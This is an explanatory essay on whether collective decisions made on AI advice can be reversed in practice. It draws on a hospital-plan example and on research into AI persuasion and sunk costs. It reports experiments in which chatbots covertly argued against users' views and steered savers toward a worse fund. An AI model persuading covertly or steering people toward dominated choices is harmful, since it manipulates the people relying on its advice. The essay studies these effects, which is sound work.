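# Formal and practical reversibility of collective decisions taken on AI advice

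## What does it take for a decision to be reversible in practice?

Collective decisions are choices that a group makes under rules binding all its members, such as a statute, a referendum result or a board's resolution. Most can be repealed, as when a parliament votes to end a law it passed a year earlier or a board drops a strategy it adopted. Yet many decisions stay in force for decades although no law prevents their repeal, and some remain after the reasons people first supported them no longer apply.

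A decision has formal reversibility if someone has the legal authority to undo it. It has practical reversibility if the people with that authority would notice that the decision was mistaken, could undo it without excessive expense or disruption, and would want to. Groups now often decide with the help of an AI adviser, an AI system whose recommendations or analysis inform the decision. Many people can receive the same argument from such a system at once, so an error in the advice can become an error they all share. The harm it does depends largely on whether the group can reverse the decision in practice.

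The British Parliament is a standard example of formal reversibility. Young (2023) explains in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty* that, on the traditional understanding, Parliament can legislate on any subject but cannot bind a later parliament. A later Act can override even statutes that British courts treat as constitutional, if Parliament makes its intention clear. The limits on Parliament are political and come from its members' consciences and voters' wishes. A codified constitution can require more for a change, such as a two-thirds majority. An ordinary British statute is therefore about as reversible as law can make it, but Parliament may still never repeal it.

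### Four conditions

A decision is reversible in practice only when there is authority to reverse it, knowledge that it was wrong, the means to restore an acceptable state, and the willingness to do so. Authority is the same as formal reversibility. It is usually the easiest condition to check, since a lawyer can find it in the statute or the company's articles.

It can be hard to know when a decision no longer suits current conditions, so someone has to have the task of checking. The legal scholar Gillette (1997), in *Rules and Reversibility*, imagines a speed limit of sixty miles per hour that suits today's cars and roads. Better engineering might later make eighty safe. The legislature could amend the limit at any time, but judges who apply a precise number have little reason to ask whether it still fits, and people who never look for changed conditions are less likely to discover them.

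The means of reversing a decision include money, buildings, trained staff, suppliers and time. The reversal has to reach an acceptable state, because an exact return to the past is almost never possible and often nobody wants it.

People may be unwilling to reverse a decision even where the other three conditions hold. Gillette gives two reasons why legislatures tend to leave statutes alone. People value what they already have above what they might get, so a group that enjoys a benefit will fight harder to keep it than a rival will to take it over. The group also probably won the benefit because it was better organised, and it still has that advantage when repeal comes up. A decision can also make its own reversal less likely by changing who gains, who votes or who decides, which scholars call functional entrenchment.

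Individuals are also somewhat reluctant to reverse course. Cho and Critcher ran four experiments with 2,524 American adults, and Holistic News' *Why We Stick With Bad Decisions* reports that only 31 per cent of participants chose a shorter route when it meant turning back. According to The Debrief's *Doubling-Back Aversion*, participants disliked deleting earlier work and saw what remained as a brand-new task, and each factor contributed separately to their reluctance. These were small tasks for people acting alone. Repealing a public project involves both factors, and other people are also watching.

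### Degrees of reversibility

All of these conditions except authority are matters of degree. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility by degree too. He describes it as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system", on a scale from flexibility through rigidity and preclusion to absolute irreversibility. A decision's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and whether anything can substitute for what it destroyed.

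Substitutability involves a value judgement. If a city fells an avenue of old lime trees, people who want shade can have it again in thirty years from new trees, but people who cared about those particular trees have lost them for good. In Verbruggen's terms, the first group gives weight to functional performance and the second to strict identity. One can measure how revocable an action is only after specifying the degree of substitutability. The measure is a cost that changes with the date of revocation. In his account, cost–benefit analysis works well for simpler decisions but poorly for the most complex ones, where the trade-offs are not monetary.

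*Reversal Costs* (Mielniczuk and Pi, 2016) uses the term in its title for the cost of undoing a decision. Taken together with Verbruggen's work, this means the reversal cost has to cover everything lost or paid in undoing the decision, including what cannot be restored. A monetary figure alone will therefore usually understate what reversal takes.

How hard a decision is to reverse also depends on who has to reverse it. In Kisarawe District in Tanzania, a British company, Sun Biofuels, took a 99-year lease on village land to grow jatropha, an oilseed shrub, and destroyed a swamp that supplied the villagers with water in the dry months. The company went bankrupt five years after starting the plantation. Anyone with earth-moving machinery could have dug the swamp out again, but the villagers could not afford to hire any and had to walk up to ten kilometres for water. Tanzanian law also had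 no procedure for returning their land rights. A decision can therefore be reversible for some people and irreversible for others, depending on their capacities, resources and values. Calling it reversible without saying who would reverse it, and with what, leaves out most of the information.

Writers often don't define reversibility or irreversibility at all. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles in which one or both concepts played a substantive part, and found that 74.7 per cent gave no definition. Some authors meant a final end, such as the extinction of a species, and others meant a change that will not reverse within a period that matters to people. The review also quotes two different definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the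 UN's climate science body. The panel's fifth assessment report compared the time a system needs to recover with the time it took to reach the disturbed state, while its sixth compared recovery time with whatever time scale is of interest. Damage that takes one year to cause and twenty to repair would be irreversible under the earlier definition but could well be reversible under the later one. The same difficulty arises when a hospital ward closes in a week and takes two years to staff again.

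The review covers only natural science, so it cannot show how politicians or their advisers use the words. But Sunstein (2010) similarly complains that irreversibility is poorly defined in public health, medical practice and environmental protection, where the idea plays a large role.

### Undoing the decision and undoing its effects

Planners of nuclear waste repositories have had to define reversibility precisely because their decisions put radioactive material deep underground. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) distinguishes reversibility, the ability in principle to reverse decisions taken while a disposal system is being set up, from retrievability, the ability in principle to recover the waste once it is in place. A government could cancel a repository with a single vote, but any waste already placed there would remain underground.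 Retrieving it at a late stage would be a second major decision, needing the same high-level scrutiny and authorisation as putting it there. It would also expose workers to radiation and might require new facilities to receive the waste.

Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, makes a similar distinction for technology in general. For a technology to be reversible, a society must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and must also be able to undo its undesirable outcomes, which may be material, institutional or symbolic. Repeal alone stops the development and deployment but does not undo the outcomes.

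Both abilities tend to shrink over time. In a waste repository, retrieval becomes harder and more expensive as operators seal the waste in place and backfill the tunnels. Bergen, drawing on an observation by Barthe, points out that reasons to retrieve the waste become more likely to arise over the same period. Engineers may need a long time to find a use for the material or a way to make it less harmful, and predictions of the repository's performance become less certain the further ahead they extend.

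David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the general pattern in 1980. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he held that a technology is controllable early on, when people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and that control has become costly and slow by the time the harms are apparent. Knowledge therefore grows as the means to act on it decline. Willingness may decline too, because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed by then, according to a restatement of the dilemma in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. A decision can therefore meet each of the four conditions at some point without ever meeting all four at once.

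### The hospital plan

This example and its figures are invented. A region runs three small hospitals. An AI adviser compares the options for the regional government and recommends replacing all three with one large hospital. The plan would cost 500 million and has an expected benefit of 560 million, so the expected gain is 60 million. That gain would disappear if the true benefit were about 11 per cent below the estimate. Every party supports the plan, the region votes for it, and any later assembly can repeal it by a simple majority.

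One month after the vote, repeal would take another vote and a modest payment to the architects, because the three hospitals are working as before and no builder has signed a contract. The practical means of reversing the decision will never be better. But nobody has learned anything since the decision, and party leaders who praised the plan in public four weeks ago would have to explain what had changed. The support of every party makes this worse, because no party gains by finding the mistake. In a divided assembly, the opposition would be collecting evidence against the plan from the first day.

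After three years, the frame of the new building is standing. One small hospital has closed and its staff have taken jobs elsewhere. The other two are still open, but their managers have put off repairs and stopped hiring because the hospitals are due to close. To reverse course, the assembly would have to cancel the construction contracts and pay the penalties, find a use for the half-built hospital or demolish it, catch up on the repairs, and recruit enough doctors and nurses to reopen the hospital that closed. The assembly now knows a good deal about building costs, but it knows hardly more about the benefit than it did at the start, because the new hospital has not yet treated a patient.

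Ten years after the decision, the hospital has been open for several years and the region has data on waiting times, survival rates and running costs. The data are hard to interpret because no small hospital is left for comparison. The region has sold the old sites, and one of them is now housing. Bus routes, ambulance stations and nurse training all centre on the new building, and many of its employees have bought homes nearby. Repealing the original decision would now have no effect, because the region has already carried it out. Going back to small hospitals would require a new building programme with its own budget, planning consents and vote.

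How much the region could recover depends on what residents want back. If they want emergency care within half an hour's drive, two new clinics might provide it, but nothing will give a town back the hospital where its people were born. The loss also affects some residents more than others. A family in the main city may never notice a change that an elderly patient without a car in an outlying valley cannot reverse on her own.

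The assembly's authority is the same on all three dates.

### What an assurance of reversibility does

If the AI adviser had told the region at the outset that "this can always be undone", that would have been true throughout as a statement about the law. It would also have affected how closely people examined the plan before voting.

It is reasonable to take less care over a decision that is easy to correct, so anyone who accepts that a decision is reversible in effect accepts that closer scrutiny can wait. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models a regulator who can examine an activity before it starts, after it starts, or both. Further information about the activity's effects on others arrives only once it is under way, when undoing it is costly. According to a Bocconi University summary of the work, high reversal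 costs favour scrutiny beforehand, while low costs and a chance to learn from results favour correction afterwards.

Experiments suggest that people plan less when they can undo their choices, and that this can serve them well. In the task described in *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making*, participants connected cities on a map within a limited road budget, either with or without the option to undo their choices. Those with the option planned less thoroughly at first, then corrected their errors and ended with better results. But undoing a choice in such a task is much easier than repealing a hospital plan. In an earlier version, *Undoing in human planning*, participants could take back their moves without constraints, and nobody else depended on the roads they had drawn. A region that believed it could undo a plan this easily, but had only the legal right to repeal it, would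 presumably plan less thoroughly and not correct its errors later.

The assurance that the plan can be reversed may also win votes. *Having second thoughts*, a doctoral thesis, reports that people generally prefer reversible decisions but often do not revise their first choice when they can. Some voters would then support the hospital plan for its option value, which is the value of being able to choose later when more is known, but never use the option. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency holds that waste programmes must tell the public that flexibility decreases with time. An adviser to the region could meet the same standard by stating what reversal would probably cost after one month, three years and ten years, and who would have to pay.

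## How strongly can AI advice move a collective decision?

An adviser who changes a few votes in a hundred can decide a close referendum, and changing one or two votes may be enough on a board of nine. Researchers have measured how much conversations with AI systems change people's opinions and, in some cases, their later actions. The effects are large when people agree to talk with the system and small when it inserts its arguments without notice, and they mostly disappear within a year.

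### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered the design and analysis of all four. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the table gives the human persuaders' effects relative to that group.

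| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research and a chance at a £1,000 prize. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier chats. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. A vote counts people for and against, so conversions matter more than average shifts. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the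 groups of human persuaders.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all types of persuader, those who made more claims moved opinions further. Accuracy made little difference, because participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

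The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the number of claims it makes. Few people could check 37 claims during a 14-minute chat, so a board that questions an AI adviser live would need someone to check its claims afterwards. Slowing the adviser down would have limited benefit, because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

An AI system can also change people's minds without being told to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI that discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. When the AI was not instructed to persuade and could offer only relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, a drop not detectably smaller than with the instruction. Conspiracy theories are an easy case because the facts mostly favor one side. A hospital plan has facts for and against it, so an adviser that only supplied facts would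 still influence the result by choosing which ones to supply.

Persuasiveness also varies between AI systems. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

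### Persuasion that nobody asked for

All of these participants had agreed to a conversation about the topic. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a chatbot that argues with people while they use it for their own purposes. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

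Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

That reasoning is convincing about the general public but weaker about people who have asked for advice. A minister who requests an options paper, or a board that questions an AI system about a merger, has already agreed to the conversation. In the hospital example, members of the regional assembly would be much like the participants who had the open conversation. Most residents would be closer to those who came across the subject only in passing, if at all.

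### From opinions to actions

A campaign gains little from changing people's minds if they don't act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

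The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. Giving people a lot of information about the issue changed opinions effectively but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. In a referendum, an AI adviser might therefore affect the result partly by getting existing supporters to vote. This is a guess, because signing an online petition takes far less effort than going to a polling station.

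None of these experiments can show whether the AI left people worse off, since a policy opinion has no agreed right answer. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) uses a choice that has one. Participants first decided how much to invest in each period, then picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. One provider charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller share of the final value. For a given investment, the fees alone determined which provider paid out more, whatever the market did. Economists call the lower-paying option dominated. Participants found it hard to tell which provider was better because the answer depended on how much they had invested.

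A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the worse fund, that share fell by 29.3 points. Human advisers working for a commission also steered people in both directions, but a chatbot presented as the bank's own raised good choices by 9.9 points more than they did when it promoted the better fund, and cut them by 13.6 points more when it promoted the worse one. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence, although *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing an intent to persuade can weaken it. A group that gains from good AI advice can therefore lose a similar amount if the advice is bad, and its members may not notice the difference.

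### Fading persuasion and lasting decisions

Chatbots can shift voters' preferences, but much of the effect fades within a month. Before the 2024 election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, researchers had chatbots argue for candidates. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten. David Rand, a senior author of the research, said that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a British experiment on policy issues, found that between 36 and 42 per cent remained after a month.

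Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, contacting their participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

This fading is reassuring when only opinions are at stake, but a vote, a signature or a contract does not fade along with the opinion behind it. In the fourth of these experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered everyone another £1. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on what people gave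 this time, but the money from the first round had already gone to the charity.

The same thing can happen with a public decision. Suppose that 45 of every 100 voters favour the hospital plan, 55 oppose it, and every opponent talks to the AI adviser just before the referendum. If the conversations change the minds of 21 per cent of the opponents, as Kalla's result suggests is possible, the plan gains 11 or 12 votes per 100 and passes by about 57 to 43. Ten months later about a seventh of the effect is left, so support is back below 47 and most voters oppose the plan again. By then the region may have signed the building contracts, which would make the decision more expensive to reverse.

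Timing therefore matters as much as strength. An effect that lasts a few weeks can decide a referendum held the following Sunday, but when a bill has several readings over a year, members have time to return to their earlier views. They might, however, consult the same adviser before each reading, and researchers have not yet established whether repeated open conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow.

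### How governments and campaigns use AI now

Most of the evidence on AI in government concerns drafting. In December 2026 the Telegraph checked 260 British government documents from the previous four months with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. According to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (2026), AI wrote all or part of 7 per cent of them, and 85 per cent of the text in one Ministry of Defence report. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics*, from September, used the same program and estimated that AI drafts one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates. It also mentions an analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature. LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* reported in October that a British and Swedish team had looked for typical AI phrasing and flagged 243 of 4,200 Westminster speeches.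 Officials told Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, that AI-written text has entered an act of parliament.

These figures are word counts, so they don't show who had the ideas. The political group Mainstream, for example, published a policy paper that Pangram flagged as mostly AI-written. Mainstream told The Economist, in an article republished by Mint as *Is AI writing taking over Westminster?*, that one author had used Claude to merge and copy-edit sections that two people had drafted separately. A minister who signs an AI-written paragraph may likewise have made every choice in it.

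Some uses are closer to advice. Dunn reports that officials use AI to summarise ministers' briefings and that the Bank of England uses machine learning to inform its interest-rate decisions. Whoever writes a summary decides which objections the minister reads, even if the summary makes no recommendation. Use of this general kind is spreading. Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* reports that 27 per cent of the 343,961 officials in the 2025 Civil Service survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week, as did half of those at the Treasury. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from July 2026, puts that department in charge of AI adoption across the Civil Service. In none of these cases does an AI system decide policy, and only 4 per cent of the public would trust one to make government decisions, according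 to one of the researchers, quoted by LBC.

AI help with drafting can nevertheless shape opinions. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with an AI assistant that researchers had set up to favour one side. The writers' views moved towards the assistant's position, and warnings before or after the task did not prevent this. An official who asks only for help with wording may end up with a slightly different view of the policy.

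In the American midterm elections of 2026, some campaigns tried to persuade voters directly with AI agents that could hold a conversation by text message. The Democratic firm Vector Political told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent more than 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia candidate, sent 23,000 messages, and about 400 recipients (1.7 per cent) had an exchange with the agent. Vector Political says that 10 to 20 per cent of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour.

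### Helping a group agree, or accept losing

An AI system can also influence a collective decision without favouring any option. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites work by Tessler et al. and Peters et al. in which AI helped people find common ground in political deliberation. Other researchers have studied what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept the result as fair.

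*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people by voice about their lives and their views on work-related policies, such as a higher minimum wage. Other participants can then see where everyone probably stands on a proposal and listen to the experiences behind those positions. In an experiment with 181 people, who all faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, using the display increased trust, understanding of others and the perceived legitimacy of the process. It did not consistently make people more willing to engage with those who disagreed. The sample was small, and the decisions had no real consequences for participants.

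Such acceptance is valuable when a group has decided well. If the decision was a mistake, acceptance could make it harder or easier to reverse. Residents who feel that the assembly heard them may stop collecting evidence against the hospital plan, which the assembly would need to recognize its mistake. Or they may stay engaged, trust the process enough to use it again, and present their evidence calmly at the next review. The experiment did not follow participants for long enough to show which happens.

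### Does laboratory persuasion matter in the world?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion has not mattered so far. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. The Republicans lost heavily, and in key races Democrats beat their polls by about four points. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT rarely found a real audience. Tadepalli thinks persuasion is easy in experiments because participants have volunteered their attention and probably do not hold their opinions very strongly.

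The advertising is the weaker part of this case. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the midterms* explains that the advertisements were mostly altered photographs and videos, some showing scenes too absurd to believe. The experiments measured conversations instead. An election result also has too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of one campaign method.

The point about attention is much stronger. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, a real but modest saving on the $100 that traditional methods cost. In the hospital referendum, the adviser would have to talk to more than 43 per cent of the plan's opponents to turn a 45 per cent minority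 into a majority. At the response rate of Parsi's campaign, it would gain about one vote in 500.

The attention problem is smaller, however, when few people decide. An AI adviser to a cabinet or a board has to reach perhaps twenty people, who have asked to hear from it. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on ministers or directors, who know more about their subject than online participants do and have staff to check claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI advantage was only modestly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0).

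A sceptic can also reply that biased advice is nothing new and that democracies have survived it. Governments have always listened to consultants with something to sell, ministers have relied on speechwriters, and savers have bought poor products from agents on commission. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so AI advice should be compared with the advice it replaces, and it could well be better. In the fund experiment, the chatbot that promoted the better product helped people more than human advisers did.

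This is a good reply to the charge that AI advisers are biased, but a weaker one to the worry that they are all biased in the same direction. Suppose each of nine board members has a separate adviser who is wrong one time in ten, and the advisers' errors are independent. A majority of the board then gets bad advice in about one decision in 1,100. If all nine members consult the same AI system, and it is also wrong one time in ten, the whole board gets bad advice in one decision in ten. The real gap is smaller, because human advisers read the same newspapers and follow the same fashions, so their errors are correlated. But they still disagree with each other, and their rivals are paid to point out their mistakes.

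Rival AI advisers could supply some of that disagreement, as long as they do not all come from the same few companies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every side had equal access to the best systems, the firms that build them could favor some sides by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

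## Why does money already spent keep a decision in place?

If voters turn against the hospital plan ten months after approving it, the region will already have paid architects, builders and suppliers. Any of that money it cannot get back is a sunk cost. Standard economic theory holds that sunk costs should not influence a decision, because they are the same whether the region continues or stops, but people often let them. However, past spending also reduces what remains to be paid, which can be a good reason to finish a project that nobody would start today. In a debate, people tend to express both reasons as "we have already spent 300 million", so it helps to calculate whether finishing the project is worth the remaining cost.

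### When to finish a bad project

Suppose the region has spent 300 million of the 500 million the hospital will cost when new population figures cut the expected benefit from 560 million to 350 million. Had the assembly known this at the outset, it would have rejected the plan, because the hospital would cost more than it was worth. But finishing now takes only another 200 million, for a net gain of 150 million, while stopping would recover 50 million from selling the land and materials, after paying the builders' penalties. The region should therefore finish. It will end up 150 million worse off than if it had never begun, but stopping would leave it 250 million worse off.

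If the expected benefit has fallen to 200 million, finishing gains nothing, while stopping still brings in 50 million. Continuing because of the 300 million already spent would be the sunk-cost error and would cost the region 50 million.

In general, a project is worth finishing if its expected benefit exceeds the remaining cost plus whatever stopping would recover. The break-even benefit was 500 million before work began and is 250 million with 300 million spent. With 450 million spent and 50 million still recoverable, it would be 100 million. Northcraft (1986) describes the same pattern in projects with large up-front costs, where a little spending near the end often yields a large return even if the project never recoups its full cost. Practical reversibility therefore declines during construction even if everyone reasons perfectly, because finishing a mistaken plan becomes worthwhile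 once the break-even point drops below its true benefit.

The assembly can check for the error by imagining that a neighbouring region receives the half-built hospital as a gift and can either finish it for 200 million or sell it for 50 million. The neighbour would ignore the 300 million, which it never paid. The assembly should make the same choice.

### The experiments

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports a questionnaire in which students imagined running an airline that had spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 per cent complete when a rival began selling a plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10 per cent of the budget. Another group was asked whether to spend $1 million building such a plane from scratch, with the same rival plane on the market, and only 10 of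 60 were in favour.

Earlier spending also affected the forecast. In a follow-up, students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 per cent on average, compared with 34 per cent among those who had not. In the hospital sum, an assembly can therefore follow the rule correctly and still go wrong if its members have become too hopeful about the benefit.

Arkes and Blumer also tested the effect with real money. They randomly assigned buyers of theatre season tickets to pay full price or receive one of two discounts. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and those with discounts used 3.3. Over the last five plays there was no significant difference. Training in economics did not seem to help. Students who had studied sunk costs that term did no better on a similar problem than students who had never taken economics.

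*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the best-known experiment on failing investments. In it, 240 business students played a company's financial executive. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others took over from an executive who had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students gave the most to the division that got the first $10 million when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Researchers call this escalation of commitment.

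Only part of that result has held up. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, closely repeated the experiment with 400 people. Participants again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, by nearly as large a margin as in the original. But they gave less to a division that had failed than to one that had succeeded, the reverse of what Staw found. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more where prospects were better. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, did find that people responded differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and had lost money on it.

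On current evidence, most people withdraw from a failing choice, but more slowly if the choice was their own. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, those who had picked the failing division still gave it $8.4 million of the $20 million, while those who had inherited it gave $7.0 million. A new government might therefore find it only somewhat easier to drop the hospital plan than the government that proposed it would.

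Across the wider literature, the average sunk-cost effect is moderate. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 measurements. For decisions about continuing a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical person who had already invested was keener to continue than about two-thirds of those who had not. The results varied widely, and in some experiments people ignored sunk costs almost entirely. Some of the measured effect may reflect a wish to finish things, which is hard to separate from a wish not to waste money. Even so, it would take about 75 more studies finding no effect to make the average effect small.

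Roth and colleagues also found that the sunk-cost effect fades with time when people decide whether to use something they have paid for, such as a theatre ticket. But for decisions about whether to put more money into a project, the effect was strongest in studies with a long gap between the two investments. Public projects usually involve the second kind of decision, so a region's attachment to the first 300 million may not wear off.

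Most of these studies rely on imaginary money, but *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021) uses a lottery that participants had to work to earn. When they were then offered a strictly better lottery in exchange, 23 per cent kept the worse one. Only about a third of this effect came from people's general tendency to value things more because they own them.

### Would an AI adviser make the same error?

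In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The table compares the model's choices with those of participants in Dhanda and colleagues' replication.

| First investment | People: given to the original division ($ million of 20) | AI model: given to the original division ($ million of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, failed | 8.41 | 4.65 |
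| Inherited, failed | 6.99 | 5.18 |
| Own choice, succeeded | 11.49 | 14.41 |
| Inherited, succeeded | 9.02 | 14.19 |

The model reacted much more strongly to results than people did, and it cut its own failures slightly more than those it had inherited. When it advised an executive who wanted to put more into a failing division, it never agreed in 500 trials. But after bad results it endorsed a switch to the other division only 12.6 per cent of the time, so it may have been reluctant to endorse any plan in that situation.

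The model behaved very differently when it discussed the investment with another copy of itself. When the two copies were equals, they escalated in 99.2 per cent of cases, compared with 46.2 per cent when one made the decision and the other only advised. The model also escalated when the researchers asked it to play an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades and whose stock options depended on it, giving the division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget on average.

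On this evidence, a region that wants a second opinion on a half-built hospital would do better to ask a single adviser rather than a team of agents, and to choose one that has no history with the project and has not discussed it with other agents. This matters because AI systems now often work in teams, and the region might reasonably think that several agents are safer than one. Newer models may well behave differently.

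### Why officials go on

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues asked 382 legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and several thousand citizens whether a government should spend another $100 million to extend a failing loan programme for a year. The government had lent $500 million to small businesses and had recovered less than it expected. Among legislators, 84 per cent voted to extend the programme, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. In Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), Sheffer and Loewen suggest that sunk-cost bias could help explain why governments persist with obsolete infrastructure projects and costly wars.

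The wording of the question makes that conclusion doubtful. According to the study's *Supporting Materials*, respondents read that officials expected a $100 million extension to recover the whole shortfall, which was $50 million or $200 million, and to return the extra $100 million as well. Anyone who believed the officials should have voted yes, because spending $100 million would bring back at least $150 million. The size of the loss made no significant difference, and because every version of the question included a loss, the results cannot be compared with those for a programme that had lost nothing. The experiment does suggest that legislators are more willing than citizens to continue a disappointing programme when a department forecasts a recovery. If an AI adviser prepares that forecast, it may have considerable influence over whether the programme survives.

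Officials can also have personal reasons to continue. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers who put more money into something they had already invested in as more competent, warm and confident. Without an earlier investment, people gave lower ratings to those who put money in. A minister who knows that continuing is a poor use of money could therefore still improve their reputation by doing so. Whyte (1993) describes a related motive, the need to prove to oneself and others that the original decision was competent.

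In the hospital example with a benefit of 200 million, if the project stops, the minister has to announce a loss of 250 million this year. Finishing loses the region 300 million in total, but there will be a hospital to open, and only someone who works out what the benefits were worth will see the loss. The parties that backed the plan have little reason to do that calculation.

Politicians expect the argument from waste to appeal to voters. In 1981, when Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton said that ending a project after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer point out that Denton and a fellow senator may have had other motives, but that both chose to defend the waterway publicly by citing the money already spent.

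### When sunk costs deserve weight

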